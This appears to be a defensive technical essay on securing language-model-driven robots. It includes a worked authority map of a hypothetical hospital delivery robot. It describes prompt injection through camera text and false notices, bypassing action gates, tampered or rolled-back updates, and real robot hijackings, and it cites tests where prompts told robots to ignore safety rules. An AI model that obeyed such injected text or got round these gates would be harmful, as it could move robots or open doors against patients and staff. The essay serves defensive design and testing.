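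Bhattarai and Vu also argue that training alone can never guarantee this kind of separation, because a model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text in one stream and an attacker can imitate the marks that distinguish them. Their proof is only a sketch, and it assumes that an attacker can defeat any learned distinction, which is much of what they set out to prove. Their practical conclusion is still reasonable, since nobody has shown how to verify that a large model will keep the two apart on every possible input. Bhattarai and Vu accept that training can make attacks succeed less often, and the difference between Haiku and Qwen is consistent with that.

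*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes a value's provenance from what caused the model to choose it. Suppose a signed errand permits two corridors, and a false notice persuades the model to take the longer one. The corridor's name comes from the errand, so it looks trustworthy, but the choice was caused by a stranger's notice. The paper's system for software agents tracks such influence and also requires authority for the action itself, including any repetition. In 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised action got through, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. A robot could not apply the strictest version to every decision, because its camera has to influence its speed and route. That version is better suited to decisions about the destination and the pharmacy door.

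A gate is also useless if the planner can bypass it. In *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), the component that carries out actions accepts only those with a signed approval from the gate. All 10,000 direct attempts to bypass the gate failed. That result is not entirely consistent with the paper's reported coverage of 99.93% in normal use, which by the paper's own definition means that about 7 attempts in 10,000 ran without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults introduced for the test.

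In a company's tests on software agents, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and one in twenty took 9.61 milliseconds or longer. Such delays hardly matter when a robot is choosing its next room, but in a loop that runs 100 times a second, the slower decisions would use almost all of the 10 milliseconds between commands.

For a ROS 2 robot, Chepuri and Srivastava suggest placing the AuthGuard-R gate between the planner and the program that carries out actions, with SROS2 protecting their identities and messages. If SROS2 allows only the gate to publish on the action topic, the planner can't bypass it. The robot must also refuse ordinary actions when the gate crashes, while keeping a few emergency actions available, such as stopping or releasing a grip.

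### Updates that replace the checks

An update can replace the gate, the permissions files or the planner, so whoever can install updates has authority over everything those parts control. The usual protection is a digital signature. The manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the new firmware, which changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. The robot verifies the signature with the matching public key before installing the file.

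Secure boot repeats the check whenever the robot starts. A small program that nobody can alter verifies the next program before running it, and each program does the same for the one after it until the whole system is running. An intruder who changes the stored software will therefore lose control at the next restart. Secure boot does not remove flaws from genuine software, though. The voice-chat service that researchers used to break into Unitree's G1 would pass the check because it came from the manufacturer.

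A valid signature also doesn't show that software is current. An attacker can install an old signed version that contains a known flaw, just as the robot in the simulated airport presented old permissions. Rollback protection prevents this by storing the lowest acceptable version number in a counter that can only increase. But if a new version turns out to be faulty, the owner can't simply go back, and the manufacturer has to release the older code again under a higher number. AuthGuard-R needs similar protection for its record of completed errands, since restoring an old copy could make a finished errand valid again.

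Uptane, an open standard for updating cars, deals with the theft of a signing key by dividing the work between two services. An image repository holds signed descriptions of every genuine software file, and the manufacturer can keep its most important keys offline. A director, which has to be online, signs instructions telling each vehicle which files to install. The vehicle installs a file *x* only if

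image repository approves *x*, and director assigns *x* to this vehicle, and *x* is not older than the vehicle allows

A thief with only the director's key cannot introduce new malicious software, but could still assign a harmful combination of genuine files. For example, the thief could assign a settings file for 5-centimetre wheels to a robot with 10-centimetre wheels. Manufacturers should therefore also sign a statement of which files belong together.

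The same applies to AI models, so one signature should cover the fingerprints of a planner's main weights, tuned file and standing instructions as a set. The robot should check the set both when it downloads the model and when it loads it, because someone could change a file in between. Notes that the robot writes for itself change too often for the manufacturer to sign, so the builder has to restrict which programs can write them and what the planner may take from them.

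The software that creates the keys needs protection too. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* describes a 2025 demonstration in which a tampered copy of the SROS2 tools secretly sent out a robot's keys while generating them. The attacker could then impersonate the robot's programs on the network, even with every security feature enabled.

There is little evidence about how robot makers secure updates, and most of it is unfavourable. HOBOT's window-cleaning robot did not check who had made its firmware, and attackers could alter Unitree's encrypted updates. Public evidence that commercial robots use rollback protection, Uptane or signed model files is hard to find, though some makers may use them without saying so. A buyer can ask for a demonstration in which the robot refuses an altered update and then a genuine but outdated one.

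## A worked map of one delivery robot

An authority map is a table showing what each component of a robot can control. To make one, a builder lists the important resources and the components, then writes down what each component is meant to control. Next, the builder finds the real connections and works out what each component can reach through them. Anything a component can reach but isn't meant to control is unintended authority. After each repair, the builder repeats the process, because the repair changes the connections.

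The hospital robot mapped here is hypothetical. Researchers have found similar faults in real products, but the numbers in this example don't indicate how common those faults are. The setting is realistic, since Changi General Hospital in Singapore describes a ROS 2 framework that links robots to door, lift, card-access, fire safety and nurse-call systems.

### What the designers intended

The map covers ten components and three resources, which makes 30 cells. The resources are motion (the wheels), energy (the relays that connect the battery to the motors and the charger), and access (the hospital's doors and lifts).

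The builder applies the authority formula to three resources, filling a cell if the component can choose where the robot goes, when current flows or which door opens, either directly or through other components. To simplify the table, the builder uses a note beside it to record any component that can only trigger a fixed response. For example, the battery manager can send the robot back to its dock by reporting a low charge, but it cannot choose another destination.

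| Component | Job | Motion | Energy | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | Lets staff enter errands | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Cloud account service | Registers users and tablets | – | – | – |
| Cloud language model | Suggests plans | – | – | – |
| Vision service | Describes camera images in words | – | – | – |
| Voice service | Turns speech into text | – | – | – |
| Planner | Turns an errand into actions | ✓ | – | ✓ |
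| Motion controller | Drives the wheels | ✓ | – | – |
| Battery manager | Switches the relays | – | ✓ | – |
| Door-and-lift gateway | Sends requests to the building | – | – | ✓ |
| Update client | Installs software | – | – | – |

The designers intended to grant authority in seven of the 30 cells. They should fill in this table before anyone inspects the robot, because it is easy to invent a reason for a connection that already exists. Filling it in also makes them settle questions they may have left open. Here, the voice service has no authority because the designers want the robot to act on a spoken request only after a member of staff confirms it on the tablet.

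### Finding the real connections

The tablet, account service and language model are outside the robot, and the other seven components run on it. *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in six other countries, recommends combining design documents, staff knowledge, configuration files and recordings of network traffic. Where these sources disagree, someone should find out why. The guidance gives priority to outside connections that can change settings or control equipment directly. On this robot, those include the connections to the account service, the language model and the update client's server.

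ROS 2 can list the programs and topics on a running robot, and the SROS2 tools can turn that list into a draft permissions file. But *SROS2* warns that the tools capture a single instant and can easily miss short-lived requests. A request to open a door may last a fraction of a second, so the builder should record events over a whole working day, including a lift ride, a blocked corridor, a return to the dock and a software update.

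Even a complete recording shows only what the programs did. The voice service may never have sent a velocity command, but it has authority over the wheels if the motion controller would accept one, so the builder has to test connections that nobody has used. The NCSC warns that active scanning can freeze or crash old devices, so these tests need care. Before testing, it is sensible to raise the wheels off the floor and disconnect the doors.

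Doors need particular attention because a request can reach them by more than one route. In the Open-RMF software, OSRF's *Doors* lists one topic for requests to the adapter and another for direct requests to the door. OSRF's *Lifts (i.e. Elevators)* describes the same arrangement for lifts. A map that showed only the route through the adapter would miss the direct one. The robot's name on a request also doesn't prove who sent it. In the forum thread *Triggering Door request earlier*, a developer who wants doors to open sooner is advised to publish the request from their own program and fill in the robot's name as the requester.

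On the constructed robot, the inspection finds three faults:

- The seven on-robot components share an open bus, so each can send any command to any other.
- The account service can issue the robot's key to anyone with an account. The key pairs a tablet with the robot, and a paired tablet also joins the bus.
- The planner runs whatever the language model or a tablet sends, including commands on topics that have nothing to do with the errand.

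The planner's fault is easy to introduce by accident. In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) describe software that lets a language model operate ROS 2 robots. It finds all the robot's topics and services and lists them in the model's prompt, so the same software works on different robots. They stress that this list does not authorise the model to use everything on it. A separate list sets out what the model may use. On a small wheeled robot, this second list allowed velocity commands, navigation goals and sensor readings, and blocked changes to settings. Without such a list, a model could get around a speed limit on one topic by sending its command on another.

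### As built: 30 cells filled

In the tables below, ✓ marks intended authority and ✗ marks unintended authority.

| Component | Motion | Energy | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Cloud account service | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Cloud language model | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Vision service | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Voice service | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Planner | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Motion controller | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Battery manager | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
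| Door-and-lift gateway | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Update client | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

Every component can control everything, and that control is unintended in 23 of the map's 30 cells. The seven components on the robot have it because the bus is open. The language model and the tablet reach the bus through the planner, and the account service reaches it by pairing a new tablet.

A real hospital robot had a fault almost this broad. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* reports that, before Version 24 of the server software, someone without a login could connect to the server that manages TUG robots and take control of them. Asher Brass, one of the researchers who reported the flaw, said in IT Brew's *JekyllBot5 could have allowed hackers to take over hospital robots* (2022) that an attacker could have moved the robots, called and ridden lifts, and opened doors and the drawers that hold medicine and laboratory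 samples. Aethon updated the server at every site and checked the firewalls, and CISA knew of no public exploit. That one connection would have filled both the motion and access cells on an authority map.

### Permissions on the bus: 18 cells

The builder starts with the bus, because any program on an open bus can bypass the other repairs. Each program on the robot gets its own identity and may publish only on the topics it needs. The planner can send driving actions and door requests but can no longer operate the relays. A paired tablet can now reach only the planner.

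| Component | Motion | Energy | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Cloud account service | ✗ | – | ✗ |
| Cloud language model | ✗ | – | ✗ |
| Vision service | ✗ | – | ✗ |
| Voice service | ✗ | – | ✗ |
| Planner | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Motion controller | ✓ | – | – |
| Battery manager | – | ✓ | – |
| Door-and-lift gateway | – | – | ✓ |
| Update client | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

This empties 12 cells but leaves 11 unintended ones. Most of those belong to components that can no longer command the wheels or doors directly but can still do so through the planner. The vision service is allowed to publish descriptions, and the planner passes them to a language model that may treat a sentence in a description as an order. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a corrupted ROS message, which might once have affected one control program, can now reach a language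 model as trusted evidence. Feng and colleagues likewise call topic permissions necessary but not sufficient.

The builder should also check that the robot enforces the permissions as written. *Procedurally Provisioned Access Control for Robotic Systems* (2018) tested this on a ROS 2 demonstration with two programs. The researchers compared the intended policy with what the middleware permitted, and sorted the differences into actions wrongly allowed and actions wrongly refused. Even in this small system, they found a way for messages to cross between subsystems in violation of the policy. That version of ROS 2 is old, but the comparison is still a good test.

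Wrongly refused actions are easier to notice because the robot stops working. *SROS2* recommends running the robot with permissions enforced, logging each refusal and refining the policy. Someone should examine each refusal before permitting the action, or this process will gradually restore the connections that the repair removed.

### A gate tied to the errand: 12 cells

Next, the builder adds a gate between the planner and the components that carry out its actions. Staff sign each errand on the tablet, and the gate blocks any movement or door request that the signed errand doesn't cover. The bus permissions now let only the gate forward these requests to the components.

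| Component | Motion | Energy | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Cloud account service | ✗ | – | ✗ |
| Cloud language model | – | – | – |
| Vision service | – | – | – |
| Voice service | – | – | – |
| Planner | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Motion controller | ✓ | – | – |
| Battery manager | – | ✓ | – |
| Door-and-lift gateway | – | – | ✓ |
| Update client | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

The vision service, voice service and language model are now advisers that can influence the planner's proposals but cannot change the signed errand.

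Leaving these six cells empty is a judgement call, because a false notice can still influence choices that the errand leaves open, such as which corridor to take. A stricter analyst could fill them and add "within the errand only". For a delivery robot, the difference between choosing a corridor and opening the pharmacy seems large enough to justify leaving them empty.

### An ownership check on the key: 10 cells

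The gate does not stop the account service from pairing a stranger's tablet with the robot. That tablet can then sign an errand, and the gate will enforce it.

*I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) reports a similar fault in the service that manages Pudu's delivery robots. The service required a valid login token but did not check whether the sender had permission to control the robot, so one customer could send another customer's robot anywhere. Pudu, which makes robots for restaurants and hospitals, has fixed the fault.

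The builder therefore adds an ownership check. The robot pairs with a tablet only if the hospital has approved that tablet with its own signature.

| Component | Motion | Energy | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Cloud account service | – | – | – |
| Cloud language model | – | – | – |
| Vision service | – | – | – |
| Voice service | – | – | – |
| Planner | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Motion controller | ✓ | – | – |
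| Battery manager | – | ✓ | – |
| Door-and-lift gateway | – | – | ✓ |
| Update client | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

The robot should make this check itself. If only the account service checked ownership, strangers with free accounts could no longer get the key, but an intruder inside the service could still issue it, so the service's two cells would have to stay filled.

### The update client

The last three unintended cells belong to the update client, because it can replace the software of the other components on the robot. The builder cannot empty these cells without giving up software updates, which the robot needs to fix security flaws.

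The builder can still constrain the client by making it require signed files, refuse old versions, and install only while the robot is docked and a staff member has confirmed the update at the robot. The safety controller and the battery's protective circuit should have separate software that the client cannot change. A malicious update could then still send the robot to the wrong ward, but it could not make the robot exceed the safety controller's speed limit.

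### New parts to trust

Each repair adds something the hospital has to trust. A corrupted gate can approve any errand, and anyone who obtains the key that signs errands can write their own. The bus permissions depend on another signing key, whose holder could give the voice service permission to drive. The ownership check depends on the hospital's list of approved tablets. The hospital also has to trust the safety controller, because if it fails, the robot has no independent speed limit.

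The final map has ten filled cells. Rows for just the gate and the errand-signing key would add four more, since each can affect both motion and access. The repairs are still worthwhile because these parts do much less than a language model or a camera service, so engineers can examine them more thoroughly and keep them away from untrusted text.

Chepuri and Srivastava list nine trusted parts for AuthGuard-R, including the clock and the program that estimates the robot's position. If someone sets the clock back, an expired errand becomes valid again. Their list omits the translator that puts the model's proposals into a standard form, although they treat it as trusted elsewhere in the paper.

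### How the count misleads

The total fell from 30 to 10, but the robot is not necessarily three times as safe, because the count ignores severity and likelihood. A cell that lets an intruder stop the robot from charging counts as much as one that lets an intruder drive the robot into a patient. The ownership check emptied only two cells, but anyone with a free account could have used them. The update client's three cells may be much harder to exploit if the manufacturer protects its signing key well. Moulard and colleagues include damage and ease of attack in their scores, and a builder could note both in each filled cell.

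The order of the repairs also changes how much each one appears to achieve. If the builder had added the gate first, all 30 cells would have stayed filled, because programs on the open bus could have bypassed it. The ownership check emptied two cells as the last repair, but would have emptied three as the first.

The total also depends on how whoever builds the map divides up the system. Treating doors and lifts as separate resources would give 40 cells, 30 of them unintended, without changing the robot. The count is therefore useful for tracking one robot through a series of repairs, but a poor way to compare two robots mapped by different people.

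The notes beside the table can matter as much as the cells. The gateway might report that a closed door is open, and the battery manager might cut motor power while the robot is in a lift doorway. The final table omits both effects because neither component can choose what the robot does next.

### A checklist for the seven paths

The builder can use the following questions and tests to check any robot that they own or have permission to test.

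| Path | Question | Test on a running robot | Change that calls for a new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital interfaces | Which outside connections reach the robot, and who needs them? | Try to connect from the visitors' Wi-Fi and from each physical port | A new app, port or remote maintenance link |
| AI model | Which words from outside can alter an action? | Show the camera a harmless marked phrase and trace where it goes | A new model, prompt, tool or source of text |
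| Firmware | Who can replace the software in the drives and boards? | Offer a spare drive an altered file and confirm that it refuses | A replacement part or new firmware |
| Identity | Can a valid login for one robot command another? | Use one test robot's login to send a harmless request to a second | A new role, key, owner or hospital site |
| Updates | Who decides what the robot installs? | Offer altered, outdated and wrong-model packages | A new update server or signing key |
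| Middleware | Which programs can publish commands that reach an actuator? | Send a zero-speed command from each program that should not drive | A new program, or two programs moved into one process |
| Controller | Who can change the settings that turn commands into movement? | Time the robot over a measured distance and compare its own speed reading | New wheels, a heavier load or changed settings |

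For digital interfaces, it is often most useful to ask whether the connection needs to exist. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) recommends recording each connection's purpose, what could happen if it were compromised, and which senior person is responsible for the risk. The record should also state whether the connection makes the equipment depend on an outside service, since that would make the equipment harder to isolate during an attack. If nobody can explain why a port is open, the builder can probably close it.

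The marked phrase in the AI test comes from Chepuri and Srivastava's suggestion to put a unique marker into an untrusted source and follow it through the translator and the logs. For this robot, the phrase could name a nurses' station that doesn't exist. If the gate accepts an action with that name as its destination, camera input can still direct the robot's motion.

The builder should also test the gate with a legitimate change. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend pairing an unsigned change of destination with an identical signed one. The gate should refuse the unsigned change and accept the signed one, because a gate that refused both would look secure but stop staff from redirecting the robot. The builder should then shut down the gate program during an errand to confirm that the robot does not start taking commands directly from the planner.

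Passing a test once shows only that the robot refused that message in that state. The middleware test, for instance, should also run just after a restart and during an update, when a security feature may not have loaded yet.

### When to redraw the map

Some changes require a new map even though the robot stays the same. For example, Automated Warehouse's *Pudu Robotics’ successfully integrates FlashBot with elevators* describes lifts that accept a robot's requests through either a local connection or the cloud. If a hospital switched from the local connection to the cloud, the robot would use the same lifts, but the map would need a separate row for the cloud service.

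Moving the language model onto the robot can also change the boundaries. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that this removes the network link an attacker could intercept, but concentrates all the processing on one device. The builder would then have to check whether the model's program can reach the bus, the stored keys or the gate's files.

Replacing the model may make an incident more likely even if the map stays the same. In ROSClaw, changing one setting replaces the model. Cardenas and colleagues gave four language models the same tools and limits, then tried prompts such as one telling the robot to ignore its safety rules. Some models proposed actions outside the limits up to 4.8 times as often as others. Every arrow on the map would be the same for all four, so after changing the model, the builder should repeat the AI tests as well as check the map.

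People will forget to report some changes. NCSC recommends keeping a version history and using passive monitoring to spot undocumented differences. On this robot, a program could compare the live list of topics and publishers with the approved map each night and alert an engineer to anything new. This check would not detect a changed wheel radius or a new tablet approval, so those records need a separate comparison.

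The map needs protection because, as the NCSC warns, such records are valuable to attackers. Together, a network address, a door name and a list of unrepaired faults could show someone how to reach the pharmacy, even though each may reveal little alone. The hospital should keep the map off the robot and limit who can read it.
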